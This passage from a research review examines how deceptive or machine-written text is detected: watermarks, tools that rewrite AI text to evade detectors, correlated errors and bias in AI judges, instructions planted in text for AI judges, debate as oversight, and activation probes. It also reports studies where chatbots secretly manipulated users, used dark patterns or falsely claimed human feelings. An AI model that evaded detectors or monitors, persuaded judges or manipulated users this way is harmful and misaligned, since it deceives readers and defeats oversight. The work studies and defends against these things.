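The number of texts needed rises steeply as the two sources become more similar. If TV were 0.05 instead of 0.2, the same guarantee would take about 1,600 texts instead of 100. But a large enough number of texts can always provide the guarantee unless the sources are identical.

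Chakraborty and colleagues also tested the idea on real text. When they gave a simple classifier two texts from the same source instead of one, its AUROC rose from 0.73 to 0.97. This gain is suspiciously large, because a second independent text would raise AUROC only to about 0.81 if the classifier's scores followed a bell curve. Something else about the paired test probably helped.

The reply works best for an account or a feed. Chakraborty and colleagues use the example of a Twitter account that may be a bot, since a platform can collect hundreds of its posts. It could also help with the two hundred comments on a planning proposal, if an official suspects that they share an author. Testing the comments together might show that the batch looks machine-made, but it would not show which residents are real.

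Pooling an account's posts to detect AI writing works best when the posts come from one source and are fairly independent. An account does not have one source if a person writes half the posts and a chatbot writes the other half. An account that posts the same complaint every morning adds little new evidence each day, and Chakraborty and colleagues show that dependent texts require larger samples.

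The argument that more text makes detection easier offers little help when a reader has only one email from a stranger, or one post from someone lying about a polling station. A long email contains more evidence than a short one, but it may have only ten sentences, and those sentences depend on each other. Schnell notes that additional text can never make the best possible detector worse, but need not reduce its errors to zero.

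### What watermarks change

A watermark is designed to keep the statistical distance between AI and human text large, even when the AI's prose sounds human. Almost no human text would match the watermark's pattern by chance. Sadasivan and colleagues accept that the ceiling on detector performance can be close to 1 for watermarked text. A watermark also reduces the number of texts that the many-samples method needs.

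However, the operator can choose a generator that doesn't add a watermark, such as an open model on their own computer. Sadasivan and colleagues think that preventing misuse requires making every major generator use watermarks. Until that happens, watermarks will mostly identify text from people with nothing to hide, such as the clinic with its leaflet.

Watermarks can also lead to false accusations. Sadasivan and colleagues showed in 2023 that outsiders could learn enough about one watermark to write text that tested as watermarked. Such an accusation would be especially damaging because people would take the watermark as proof.

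### Tests on fixed sets of text

Results on fixed test sets vary widely between detectors. Tufts, Zhao and Li (2025), in *A Practical Examination of AI-Generated Text Detectors for Large Language Models*, found settings in which a detector with a 1% false positive rate caught none of the machine text. In Jabarian and Imas's (2025) test, the detector Pangram missed almost no machine text.

In *Base Models Look Human To AI Detectors* (May 2026), Xu, Zhong and colleagues found that even the best commercial detectors mistake text from base models for human writing. A *base model* has learned to continue text but has not yet been trained to be an assistant. The researchers gave Llama-3-8B, a small open model, the first sentence of each of 256 human-written passages and scored only what it wrote next.

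| Generator | Average "human" score, GPTZero | Average "human" score, Pangram |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | 96.7% | 98.8% |
| Same model after assistant training | 30.3% | 17.1% |

These are average scores, not detection rates, but they limit the possible detection rates. The base model's texts averaged 98.8% on Pangram, so at most 2.4% of them can have scored 50% or lower. For GPTZero, the limit is 6.6%. The researchers found similar gaps with a second family of models.

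Xu and colleagues conclude that the detectors respond more to the effects of assistant training than to anything common to all machine text. This gives some support to the premise of Sadasivan and colleagues, who had in mind a model that has only learned to imitate people. It doesn't prove that TV is small for base models, because the detectors may have seen little base-model text in training. Base models are also awkward to use for deception, because they continue whatever text they are given and don't reliably follow a request for, say, a misleading article about a bike lane.

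Perrone and Romano (*ARB*, July 2026) tested free detectors on rewritten text. They started with 1,800 news articles, stories and web pages written by humans. For each one, four small open models each wrote a new text on the same topic, rewrote their own text, and rewrote the human original. None of the instructions mentioned detectors. The table gives detection rates at a 1% false positive rate.

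| Detector | AI text | AI text that the same AI rewrote | Human text that an AI rewrote |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fast-DetectGPT | 91% | 78% | 31% |
| Binoculars | 94% | 83% | 15% |
| RADAR | 67% | 65% | 12% |

Two other detectors caught under 3% in every column. RADAR's developers trained it to withstand paraphrasing, and it did so when the original was machine-written, but it missed most of the rewritten human texts. The human origin may not fully explain this, because the models changed more of the wording when rewriting human text than when rewriting their own.

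Fast-DetectGPT's detection rate fell by two-thirds on the rewritten human text, but its AUROC fell only from 0.99 to 0.87. A reader who saw only the AUROC would think the detector was still fairly good.

Whether these misses matter depends on why the reader wants to know if a text is AI-written. If a doctor writes an accurate article and has a chatbot tidy the prose, a detector that doesn't flag it has done readers no harm, but it has failed an editor who promised to publish no machine-written prose.

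### Generators that try to escape detection

The earliest results on text rewritten to avoid detection were bad for detectors. Sadasivan and colleagues tested detectors and generators that are now obsolete. They had AI models rewrite machine-written news passages of about 300 tokens (words or parts of words). At a 1% false positive rate, rewriting cut the detection rate from 99.3% to 9.7% for one watermark and from 100% to 60% for a trained OpenAI classifier.

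Newer commercial detectors did better in an easier test by Epoch AI in June 2026, missing 10% to 18% of the texts that imitated a particular author's style.

Companies now sell tools that rewrite AI text to pass as human. *Humanized but Still True?* (Wang, Zhu and Chen, 2026) examined 11 of them, using the October 2026 results of a public leaderboard that runs each tool on the same 33 AI-written texts. Seven commercial detectors scored the rewrites. The average "human" score ranged from 13% for the least successful tool to 96% for the most successful, and nine of the 11 scored at least 60%. A buyer cannot rely on any given tool to work, but most beat the detectors more often than not.

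The researchers also ran a controlled test with 92 human-written passages from US federal agencies. Commercial AI models rewrote each passage in typical machine prose, and an open rewriting model then made these versions sound more human. The detection rates below are for a 5% false positive rate.

| Detector | AI versions | After the second rewriting |
|---|---|---|
| Jev | 73% | 57% |
| Fast-DetectGPT | 8% | 20% |
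| Binoculars | 5% | 8% |
| RoBERTa | 4% | 20% |
| RADAR | 4% | 5% |

Jev is a general-purpose model that answers multiple-choice questions by giving a probability for each option. The researchers asked it one question about who had produced the text and gave it no examples. The other four detectors are older and free. The second rewriting made the text harder for Jev to catch but somewhat easier for Fast-DetectGPT, Binoculars and RoBERTa, so text that escapes one detector may be easier for another to catch. RADAR caught no more than guessing would at this threshold, and its AUROC fell from 0.72 to 0.65.

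The older detectors also seem to have fallen behind even when no one tries to evade them. When 2026 models wrote versions of human texts, Fast-DetectGPT and Binoculars had AUROCs of 0.39 and 0.37, worse than the 0.5 expected from guessing. Both detectors tended to rate the AI version as more human than the original, even though the models had been told to write stereotyped machine prose.

### Whether updated detectors recover

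Detectors recover from ordinary changes of generator once they are updated. Nakajima and Mizuno's detectors sometimes failed on models newer than their training data, but caught nearly all of a model's text once they were trained on that model's output. Desai and colleagues found that general-purpose models also became much better detectors over a period when generators were improving too.

There is less evidence on text that someone has deliberately disguised. Encouragingly, Jev caught more than half of the rewrites, which the older detectors mostly missed. But Wang and colleagues set each detector's threshold on the same 92 human passages used for scoring, so the detection rates are somewhat inflated. At its ordinary threshold, Jev labeled 24% of the human originals as AI-written. Wang and colleagues tested no commercial detectors and used only government prose.

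Even at these favorable rates, readers would get many false alarms. If 5% of someone's reading were disguised machine text, and Jev caught 57% of it while flagging 5% of human text, only about 37% of its flags would be correct. Under ordinary conditions, the best authorship detectors' flags are almost always correct. Operators who disguise their text may be able to make those flags unreliable, at least until the detectors catch up. None of these studies follows a detector and the tools used to evade it through several rounds of updates, so they can't show which side gains over time.

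### Whether the deception has to stay in the text

Detectors of false or misleading text may have a more durable target than detectors of machine-written text. An operator loses little by removing signs that a machine wrote the text, but the text must still create a false belief to serve its purpose. For example, a man who wants to keep his neighbours from voting can change every word of his post, but he still has to tell them somehow that the polling station is closed.

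This argument is sound for plain lies that someone can check, but it is weaker for other kinds of deception, because a writer can give readers a false belief without writing a false sentence. For example, a writer who expects a fact-checker can stop claiming that a bike lane made a street dangerous and instead report three accidents there. The deception then depends on what the writer leaves out, which is much harder for AI judges to detect.

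Sometimes the text itself contains no sign of deception, as with the fraudulent charity appeal. A campaign can also spread its deception over many messages, none of which is misleading on its own.

The argument also fails when the deception lies in passing off machine-written text as human. If a chatbot writes a hotel review as an invented guest, rewriting the review to sound human removes the main evidence that it is fake, and the deceiver does not have to leave any other evidence.

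The subtle rewrites in Persuaficial suggest that persuasion can become much harder to detect even when it stays in the text. The detectors had probably relied on forceful wording, which an operator can remove as easily as the signs of machine authorship. The argument that persuasion stays in the text therefore gives little support to detectors that look for manipulative language.

Fact-checkers are more likely to keep pace with generators than detectors that look for signs of AI writing, and Wang and colleagues' audit of the rewriting tools supports this. The researchers checked whether numbers, dates, names and quoted passages from each source survived in the rewrite. All 11 commercial tools changed or dropped at least one of these details in 35% to 65% of the documents that contained any, but most of the changes were to quoted passages. Across the 11 tools, about 87% of the numbers and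 names survived unchanged, and the open rewriting model kept at least 97% of them. If a false claim depends on a number or a name, a rewrite that hides signs of AI writing will therefore usually keep that detail, and a fact-checker can still check it.

Tools that escaped detection more often kept somewhat fewer facts, but the link was not statistically reliable (correlation −0.46, 95% confidence interval −0.65 to 0.08). A real trade-off between escaping detection and keeping the facts would make disguise less useful, and with 11 tools, the study could easily have missed one.

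The tools also put errors into honest texts. One changed advice to rest two or three days before an event into advice to take it easy the day before. The audit's checker missed this because the same number appeared elsewhere in the rewrite. If a clinic ran its leaflet through such a tool after the nurse had checked it, the printed version could give wrong advice. A fact-checker would be right to flag the leaflet, but the flag wouldn't show whether anyone had meant to deceive.

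A deceiver can also evade detection by telling a smaller lie. *Many Ways to Be Fake* found that models miss articles that slightly misrepresent a fact far more often than ones that an AI has made up. However, Hackenburg and colleagues found that persuaders who made more factual claims changed opinions more, so a deceiver who makes fewer claims may persuade less.

The more false claims a text makes, the more likely a fact-checker is to catch at least one. Suppose a fact-checker catches each false claim half the time, independently of the others. A text with one false claim then gets through half the time, but a text with five gets through only about 3% of the time. The many-samples reply therefore also applies within a single email, with claims as the samples. But the more true claims an honest text makes, the more likely the fact-checker is to wrongly flag at least one.

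### Detection and persuasion on the same texts

How much effectiveness a deceiver loses by avoiding detection is still unknown, because no study has measured both together. Modzelewski and colleagues measured how well detectors found subtle persuasion, but not whether the texts changed readers' beliefs. Wang and colleagues measured detection and how well facts survived, but used ordinary essays, emails and news that were not meant to deceive. Hackenburg and colleagues measured persuasion but did not ask the AI to hide it. Shen and colleagues came closest. They measured how conversations with a chatbot affected people and ran several detectors on those conversations, but the chatbot was not set up to evade the detectors.

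The missing experiment would start with texts known to mislead people. A generator would produce several versions of each, under increasing pressure to avoid a particular detector. The researchers would record how often the detector flagged each version and show the versions to randomly chosen readers to see how many formed the false belief. They would put honest texts on the same subjects through the same process to measure false alarms.

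A detector would protect readers even from text it failed to flag if evading it forced deceivers to write text that misled far fewer people. If the evasive text misled just as many, the detector would protect readers only from operators who had not adapted.

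## What goes wrong when one AI judges another

Many of the detectors described so far are language models, like the generators whose text they examine. This helps detectors improve along with generators, but they also have language models' weaknesses. A detector may make the same mistakes as the generator, favour its prose, be swayed by its arguments or follow instructions planted in its text. It also nearly always has less information than the person or firm behind the text.

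### Shared mistakes

Developers train language models on much the same material, so different models often get the same things wrong. If the clinic's chatbot had put a popular myth about blood pressure in the leaflet, a detector trained on the same websites might have accepted it.

A second opinion may add little. Suppose two detectors each miss 10% of lies. If their errors are independent, both miss the same lie only 1% of the time (10% of 10%). If they miss exactly the same lies, the figure is 10% and the second detector is useless. In general, the share of lies that both miss is

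0.01 + 0.09ρ,

where ρ is the correlation between their errors, from 0 for unrelated errors to 1 for identical ones.

Hossain, Yousefi and Lim measured this correlation in *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) by asking AI judges which of two answers was better, on questions where the preferred answer was already known. They made ten judges by giving each of five small open models two different prompts, and the average correlation was 0.21. For three leading models from different companies, GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5, it was 0.56. If the errors of the two detectors in the example had a correlation of 0.56, about 6% of lies would get past both.

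A panel of *n* judges with average correlation ρ contains about as much independent evidence as

*n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)ρ)

independent judges. By this formula, the ten small judges were worth about 3.5 and the three leading models about 1.4. On 400 questions the leading models were right 92% of the time on average, and their majority vote was right 93% of the time. Three independent judges of that accuracy would have reached about 98%.

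Using leading models from different companies did not make their errors more independent. Their errors were about as correlated (0.42) as those of three Gemini models (0.40). The errors of leading and small models were much less correlated (0.07), but the small models were wrong so often that a mixed panel of 11 did slightly worse than the three leading models alone. On a second test set, where the leading models were right only about 70% of the time, the mixed panel did better than they did. Mixing models seems to help most when the best judges are not very accurate.

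The problem may grow as models improve. In *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025) compared the mistakes of 130 models on multiple-choice questions. They counted only agreement beyond chance, and compared each model only with models of similar accuracy from other developers. The more accurate the models were, the more their mistakes overlapped. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found the same trend, and more overlap between models from the same developer.

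A different kind of AI judge may not help either. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) compared ordinary language models with Jev, the multiple-choice model that caught over half of the disguised texts in Wang and colleagues' test. When scoring work against a list of criteria, the language models also made nearly all of Jev's confident errors.

Discussion between judges does not reliably correct their errors either. Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, gave some AI judges a true general belief about a topic and others a false one, then had them discuss a specific question in panels. In panels of three copies of one model, judges who alone held the right answer gave it up 26% of the time, while judges who alone held the wrong answer corrected it 18% of the time. Panels of seven judges drawn from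 different models did better, with discussion raising their accuracy from 58% to 64%. Some of that benefit may not carry over to ordinary use, because the researchers planted the false beliefs, whereas real models already have false beliefs in common.

The best remedy for errors that the two models share is evidence from outside them, such as a polling station's official hours or a medical guideline. Shared errors matter less for deliberate lies than for honest mistakes. If an operator tells a chatbot to contradict a well-known fact, a detector with similar training has probably learned that fact too. But an operator who can use the same model as the detector can test several lies in private and publish one that the model accepts.

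### A preference for machine text

*LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations* (Panickssery and colleagues, 2024) reported that leading models could pick out their own summaries and tended to prefer them. According to *Breaking the Mirror* (2025), a paper on reducing this bias, the models that were better at recognising their own text also favoured it more. Extra training strengthened both tendencies. A reader's detector might therefore be too lenient if it runs on the same model that wrote the text.

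Using a different model as the judge does not fully remove the bias. Goel and colleagues had nine models grade 39 models' written answers to exam-style questions, without an answer key. The judges gave higher marks to models whose mistakes resembled their own, even after the researchers controlled for each model's accuracy (partial correlations of 0.35 to 0.65). For example, the judge Qwen2.5-72B marked 71% of the answers by its smaller relative Qwen2.5-7B as correct, but only 67% of those by Llama-3.1-70B. Yet Llama did better on the multiple-choice version of the test, scoring 51% to Qwen2.5-7B's 41%.

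Shared mistakes may also explain most of this favouritism. A judge with no answer key will mark a wrong answer as correct if it would have given the same answer itself.

*Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* (2026) argues that early tests did not separate self-preference from good judgement. A strong model that always prefers its own answers to a much weaker model's may be right. A fair test measures how often a judge prefers its own answer when that answer is worse.

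These experiments also measured judgments of which answer was better, not of whether a text deceived anyone. The closest evidence on detection comes from Modzelewski and colleagues, who had models judge AI paraphrases that the same models had written. The models did almost as well on these as on the human originals, so they do not seem to have been much more lenient towards machine prose. Self-preference is therefore a reason to test a detector on text from its own model, but it is probably a smaller problem than shared mistakes.

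### Judges that can be persuaded

Deceptive text is often persuasive, and its persuasive language may also affect the AI that judges it. *Can You Trick the Grader?* (2025) tested whether such language changes the scores that AI judges give to solutions to maths problems. Maths is a good test because persuasive language has no bearing on whether a solution is correct. All 14 judges were susceptible, and they frequently gave incorrect solutions higher scores when these contained persuasive language. The most resistant judge was GPT-4o, whose scores rose by up to 4.2%.

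Newer AI judges can also become less accurate after reading an argument. Carro and colleagues asked Claude Sonnet 4 to choose the true statement from pairs about little-known technologies. Sonnet then questioned a stronger model, Claude Opus 4.5, which argued for the true statement half the time and the false one half the time. Sonnet was right 84% of the time before these conversations and 77% afterwards.

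Removing emotional or boastful language from a text would not necessarily protect an AI judge. *A Plausible Explanation Is Enough to Mislead Multimodal Judges* (2026) tested AI judges that examine pictures and text together by giving them misleading explanations written with 41 techniques. Three models rated how much each technique used persuasive rhetoric such as flattery, urgency or appeals to authority. Their ratings agreed closely but did not predict how much a technique harmed the judges' verdicts, so a plain explanation could mislead a judge as much as a florid one.

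A better defence is to show the judging model only the extracted claims and the evidence, without the surrounding argument. This still has the known weaknesses of claim-by-claim checking, such as failing to catch omissions and fabricated evidence. It can't protect a manipulation detector, which has to read the language that might influence it.

### Instructions in the text

A language model receives both its instructions and the text it is examining as words, so it may treat a sentence in the text as an instruction, such as an instruction to approve the document. That sentence may be in a part of a web page that human readers never see.

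Developers can mark where the outside text begins and ends and train the model not to follow instructions inside it. They can also limit the harm by restricting the detector to returning a verdict. These measures don't guarantee that the verdict is sound. But there is rarely any reason for an honest leaflet or charity letter to address the reader's software, so a detector that finds a sentence addressed to software can report it as a warning sign in itself.

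### What the judge does not know

The sender of a charity appeal knows whether the child it describes exists, while a detector has only the text and whatever it can look up. The detector may also be a smaller model than the generator, and so worse at following a complicated argument.

An author who is being questioned can steer the conversation away from the evidence, so questioning alone is not enough. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) describes experiments by Michael and colleagues (2023) in which human judges questioned a single human expert who might be arguing for the wrong answer. Many of the judges' errors arose because the expert had obscured the relevant evidence.

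Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018), in *AI safety via debate*, proposed adding an opponent:

1. Two AI systems receive the same question and each gives an answer.
2. They take turns making short statements.
3. A judge, who may know much less than either, reads the exchange and picks a winner.
4. Each system's only goal is to win.

"AI safety via debate" gives an example in which two AI systems, Alice and Bob, advise a person on where to go on holiday, and that person judges the debate. Alice suggests Alaska and Bob suggests Bali, which sounds warmer. Alice replies that the person's passport will not arrive in time for Bali, and Bob replies that an express service takes only two weeks. The judge had not thought of the passport or the express service, but can assess each once one of the systems mentions it.

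The proposal was to train AI systems to be honest by having them debate. If lies usually lose, the systems should learn to tell the truth. This depends on the proposal's stated central claim that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie."

A mathematical analogy supports the claim. Suppose Alice states how many prime numbers there are below a million, and the judge can only add and check whether a single number is prime. Alice must also give a count for each half of the range, and the two counts must add up to her total. If the total is false, at least one of these counts is false too, and her opponent, Bob, points to it. Alice then has to split that half in the same way, and they repeat the process. After about 20 rounds only one number is left, and the judge can expose the false total by checking whether that number is prime.

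A judge that can run only quick checks can settle far harder questions with the help of two perfect debaters than alone. Such debates can provably decide every problem in PSPACE, the class of problems that a computer can solve with a moderate amount of memory but possibly an enormous amount of time. The proof assumes that the debaters play perfectly and that the judge never gets the final check wrong, but both human and AI judges make mistakes.

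Irving and colleagues also point out that debate cannot settle how a coin landed if nobody ever reveals it. This limits how far debate can protect readers. A debater could refute the bike-lane article by producing the earlier accident figures, because the council holds them and the judge can check them. But without outside records, the judge would learn nothing from a debate about whether the child in the charity letter exists.

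### Debate with human judges

An early test gave encouraging results. In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024) had AI debaters argue over two possible answers to a question about a science-fiction story. Only the debaters, not the judges, could read the story. A tool marked quotations that matched the story exactly, so the judges knew which were genuine. For comparison, other judges questioned a single AI adviser that argued for the right answer half the time.

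More persuasive debaters made the judges more accurate, because persuasive skill helped the debater with the right answer more than its opponent. But AI judges that heard from only one adviser were less accurate when that adviser was more persuasive. If this holds generally, a persuasive text generator is most dangerous when no one presents the opposing case.

Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025), in *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, studied a subject on which people already had strong views. They asked 68 people, half of them sceptical of mainstream views on COVID-19, to judge factual claims about the disease. Carro and colleagues recruited 507 people for several experiments on new or little-known science and technology, such as supersonic aircraft, and chose topics so that roughly half the participants would start with a mistaken general belief.

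The table shows how often human judges were right without help and then with it. A coin toss would score 50%.

| Study | Single adviser | Debate |
|---|---|---|
| Khan and colleagues, stories the judges had not read | 60% → 78% | 60% → 88% |
| Rahman and colleagues, COVID-19 claims | 61% → 60% | 63% → 70% |
| Carro and colleagues, science and technology | 51% → 49% | 41% → 58% |

Debate beat a single adviser in each experiment, but judges did much better when they could rely on verified quotations. In Carro and colleagues' experiment, the judges' final accuracy was not far above chance. Debate may have done more to weaken their wrong first impressions than to lead them reliably to the truth. Combining the judges' votes in small groups raised final accuracy to 62.5%, or 65% when confident votes counted for more, but someone reading alone can't use this method.

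In Rahman and colleagues' experiment, debate's clearest benefit was protecting correct beliefs. Judges with mainstream views switched from a correct answer to a wrong one in 23% of sessions with a single adviser, compared with 9% of debates. Sceptics' final answers were more accurate after debates than after sessions with a single adviser, but the difference was small enough to be due to chance.

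These comparisons make a single adviser look worse than most real ones, because the researchers assigned it the wrong answer about half the time. In *Confirmation bias*, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025) tested a more ordinary situation. They told people that an AI was usually but not always right, and used questions on which it was right 75% of the time. Some participants first read the AI's arguments for both possible answers, which made them more accurate when the AI was wrong, but not overall. In a second study, people who researched the AI's answers online became more confident in them, including the wrong ones.

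Debate also does not fully protect human judges from rhetoric. In *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026) had AI debaters argue about who committed the crime in a detective story. In most of the debates, one side used a rhetorical trick: padding, needless jargon, logical fallacies, or an early claim meant to anchor the judge's view. Each of 369 people judged one debate. The tricks moved verdicts by 8.6 percentage points (95% confidence interval 2.9 to 14.2) towards the side that used them, whether that side was right or wrong.

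The effect of ordinary rhetoric might be smaller, because the researchers kept only debates in which the trick had changed the verdict of at least one AI judge. The 30% of participants who correctly identified the manipulative side chose it 48% of the time, compared with 63% for everyone else. That suggests a warning might help, though people who spot tricks may also be better judges in general. Participants who said they had relied on physical evidence were right 77% of the time, and the others 46%.

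Judges were also right more often when the truthful side spoke first (63% versus 41%). Liu and colleagues attribute this to speaking order, but the truthful side always spoke first in two of the four stories and second in the other two, so the stories where it spoke first may have been easier to judge.

### Debate with AI judges

A reader who wants a quick warning would need an AI judge, and the results for AI judges are less consistent. Khan and colleagues' AI judges were right 48% of the time without help and 76% of the time with debate. In *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*, Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024) found that debate beat a single adviser randomly assigned an answer to argue for, on every kind of task tested, including maths and coding. But when the debaters had no information that the judge lacked, debate did not consistently beat letting the judge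 answer alone.

Carro and colleagues found similarly mixed results with newer models. Debate raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from 85% to 90%. Accuracy fell from 85% to 79% for Claude Sonnet 4, a drop that narrowly missed statistical significance, and from 72% to 48% for the small open model Gemma-3-4B. The weakest judges may be the least able to use debate, even though they need the most help.

In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026), one model solved a coding or logic problem, a critic agreed or disagreed with the solution, and a weaker model judged whether the solution was correct. In three of five pairings of models, the critic improved the judge's F1 score, averaged over correct and incorrect solutions, by 7 to 16 points, mainly by making the judge less likely to accept wrong solutions. In the other two pairings, the critic made no difference.

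The critic helped only when it was better than the judge at recognising wrong solutions and the judge checked its objections. In the two failed pairings, the judge mostly summarised the critic's objection instead of checking it. Five pairings are too few to establish a rule, but it is plausible that a critic's argument can mislead a judge that considers only how convincing it sounds, and this also fits the evidence on persuadable judges.

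A single independent critique gave most of the benefit of debate, and further rounds of argument added almost nothing. A reader's detector could therefore get much of that benefit by having one capable model look for the strongest objection to a text and another check that objection. The method may work less well on a news article than on code and logic problems, which have definite answers.

Debate makes up for a gap in skill better than a gap in information. In Khan and colleagues' experiment, both debaters had read the whole story, but a critic working for a reader would not have the operator's private files or know the operator's aim.

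### Looking inside the model

The company that runs a generator has another option, which is to examine the model itself as it writes. A language model represents text as long lists of numbers, called *activations*, that change with every word. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (2025) describes the most commonly proposed method, a *probe*, which is a small classifier that reads these numbers:

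1. Researchers record the activations while the model produces honest answers and deceptive ones.
2. They train the probe to tell the two apart. The simplest kind multiplies each number by a weight and adds up the results.
3. They run the probe on new answers and flag those with high scores.

*Caught in the Act* (Boxo, Yoo and colleagues, 2025) tested probes on arguments written by open models. The probes did no better than chance on the smallest models, which had 1.5 billion parameters. They were right 70% to 80% of the time on models with more than 7 billion parameters, and over 90% of the time on versions trained to reason step by step. But if 5% of answers were deceptive, and a probe correctly classified 90% of both the honest and the deceptive ones, only about a third of the answers it flagged would be deceptive.

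Probes can also fail when the writing style changes. Kumar (2026), in *Pressure-Testing Deception Probes in LLMs*, found that probes with standard training had this weakness, but that training on more varied styles restored AUROC to about 0.98 on unseen styles. More fundamentally, it is unclear whether a model has any consistent internal sign of deception. If different kinds of deception work differently inside the model, a probe trained on one kind may miss another.

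A reader who has only the text cannot use this method, because the text does not contain the generator's activations. The reader could run the text through another model and examine its activations, but these would show how the second model processes the text, not how the first model produced it. Readers would have to depend on the company to run the probe and report the result honestly, and an operator who runs an open model privately has no reason to do either.

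Even a perfect probe would miss some deception. If a campaigner tells a chatbot only about the three accidents that happened after the bike lane was built and asks for a news report, the chatbot may write a misleading article without any internal sign of deceit, because the campaigner had already left out the other facts.

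## Whether warnings protect readers

Warnings do not always change what readers believe or do. In Gallegos and colleagues' experiment, labeling messages as AI-written did not make them less persuasive. More detailed warnings have worked well in some trials and failed in others, and some of the successful ones did not involve a detector.

### A detector that makes no mistakes

The largest effect comes from the trial in *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster*, with 488 people in the US.

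1. Each participant rated eight statements from 0 to 100 for how true they were, then picked a topic from among those where their belief and confidence were lowest.
2. They exchanged seven to ten messages about it with an AI agent that was secretly pursuing a harmful aim. If someone asked about managing money, for example, the agent might nudge them towards high-risk decisions.
3. For 238 of them, the DISARM interface exposed the agent's tactics during the chat. The other 250 talked to the same agent in a plain chat window.
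4. Everyone rated the statement again.

DISARM stayed hidden until the chatbot's third reply. Users then saw a notice that the chatbot could be manipulative, which also named the kind of pressure in its latest reply (emotional, cognitive or social). From then on, a small tag marked every reply that used a manipulative tactic. Clicking on a reply highlighted the manipulative phrase, named the tactic, and explained in a sentence how it might be working and what hidden aim it might serve. Users could also open a summary of the whole conversation, laid out like a nutrition label, with the share of replies that used a tactic and a note on what a healthier assistant would have done.

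Belief in the statement moved 15.3 points towards the agent's aim without DISARM and 3.3 points with it, a 78% reduction. The 95% confidence interval for the difference runs from about 8 to 16 points, so the benefit is unlikely to be due to chance.

Because DISARM took its tags from the agent's own plan, the trial shows what the interface can do without detection errors. The researchers' attempt at a real classifier had failed, so nobody should expect a product to achieve 78% today. It is also hard to guess how much of the benefit a flawed detector would keep, since one correct warning might make a reader wary of the whole conversation, but after two or three silly ones they might ignore the rest.

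The design probably made the effect larger than it would be elsewhere. The researchers used harmful aims and statements that had produced the largest belief shifts in Shen and colleagues' earlier study, so a warning had more influence to remove. Participants who had just read several times that the agent was manipulating them could also have guessed that the researchers hoped they would resist. The notice, tags, explanations and summary all appeared together, so the trial can't show which of them caused the effect.

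The warnings changed people's opinion of the agent more than how they talked to it. On a seven-point scale, trust in its good intentions was 3.5 with DISARM and 5.0 without, and ratings of its ethics fell more than ratings of its ability. But of the 1,927 messages that DISARM users sent, the researchers classified about 40% as showing no resistance, 28% as disputing the content of the advice ("Provide citations."), and fewer than 5% as challenging the agent's motives. These figures seem to include messages sent before the first warning, so people may have resisted more after it than the figures suggest.

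People who went along with the agent in more of their messages also moved further towards its aim (correlation 0.28). That doesn't prove arguing back protects people, since those who were harder to persuade may have argued more.

### Alerts from a real classifier

Poonsiriwong and colleagues tested alerts from a working classifier, which wrongly flagged about a quarter of ordinary replies. In the study, 150 people in the US used a chatbot to plan a week in Paris and to research a work presentation on social media. At ten points the chatbot used a dark pattern to push a recommendation, and the participant decided whether to follow it.

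The detector, AI Watchdog, appeared as a cartoon dog beside the chat. When the classifier flagged a reply, the dog barked and the user saw the suspected dark pattern and a question to think about, but no advice on what to do. The researchers compared these alerts with a briefing before the chat and with no protection.

| Group (30 people each) | Steered recommendations followed |
|---|---|
| No protection | 71.7% |
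| Briefing on the five dark patterns | 60.0% |
| Briefing, then writing an example of a dark pattern | 59.3% |
| Alerts that the user could dismiss | 53.7% |
| Alerts that required a written reply | 63.0% |

Only the dismissable alerts had a statistically significant effect compared with no protection. The effect was clearest when the chatbot praised the worse of two hotels. Half of the unprotected group chose that hotel, compared with 13% of those who got the alerts.

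The researchers had predicted that requiring a written reply would protect people best, because making people stop and think has reduced their reliance on bad AI advice in some one-off decisions. But the requirement gave no clear gain in this study. People in that group received about 13 alerts in 28 replies, each of which blocked the chat until they typed something. Poonsiriwong and colleagues suggest that writing competed for the attention people needed to examine the advice, or led them to persuade themselves to accept it, though they did not measure either. The nine-point gap between the two kinds of alert could be due to chance.

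Participants could flag any message they found suspicious, but 80% flagged none of the manipulative ones. Those with dismissable alerts flagged 4.3% on average, about the same as the unprotected group, and reported no greater awareness of dark patterns afterwards. The alerts may have changed people's choices without changing what they noticed, or people may have seen no point in flagging a message after an alert had already warned them about it.

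Noticing a trick also didn't guarantee that people would resist it. Across all the groups, people flagged 14% of the chatbot's false claims to have human memories and feelings, a higher share than for any other trick, but followed 73% of the recommendations that came with them. They flagged only 4% of the flattery and followed 77% of the recommendations that came with it.

All of these figures are rough because each group had only 30 people. Nobody had to pay for the hotel or give the presentation, so participants had little reason to check the advice carefully. The measure covered only steered recommendations, so it can't show whether the alerts also made people reject good suggestions.

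The dog may have helped mainly by repeatedly reminding people to be careful, rather than by barking at the right replies, since it barked at nearly half of the replies. Comparing it with a dog that barked at random would have been a good test of this, but the trial did not include one.

### A warning that needs no detector

A fixed notice can also reduce persuasion. Orchinik and Rand (2026), in *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion*, ran two preregistered experiments with 3,208 Americans in total. Participants gave their view on a political question, talked with a language model that tried to change it, and gave their view again. The model usually argued against their starting position. The first experiment used GPT-4.1 on housing policy, and the second used Grok 4.5 on one of 15 political topics.

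Before the conversation, some participants read a short warning that language models can sound confident without being accurate or balanced, that someone can prompt them to persuade or manipulate, and that they may present information selectively. Everyone in this group read the same warning, whatever the model went on to write.

Across both experiments, warnings reduced the change in people's views by 48% (95% confidence interval 37% to 60%). The reduction was 46% when excluding participants in the second experiment who also learned which side the model would argue.

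The "about half" figure is less certain than that interval suggests. On the 100-point scale, the pooled reduction was only 2.1 points, a quarter of the 8.4 points that people moved on average without a warning. The two averages probably give different weight to topics on which people moved a lot and topics on which they barely moved. The true reduction in persuasion could also be larger than 48%, because some of the movement may not have been persuasion. People who start with an extreme rating tend to give a milder one the second time, and no warning would prevent that. The paper has not yet been peer reviewed.

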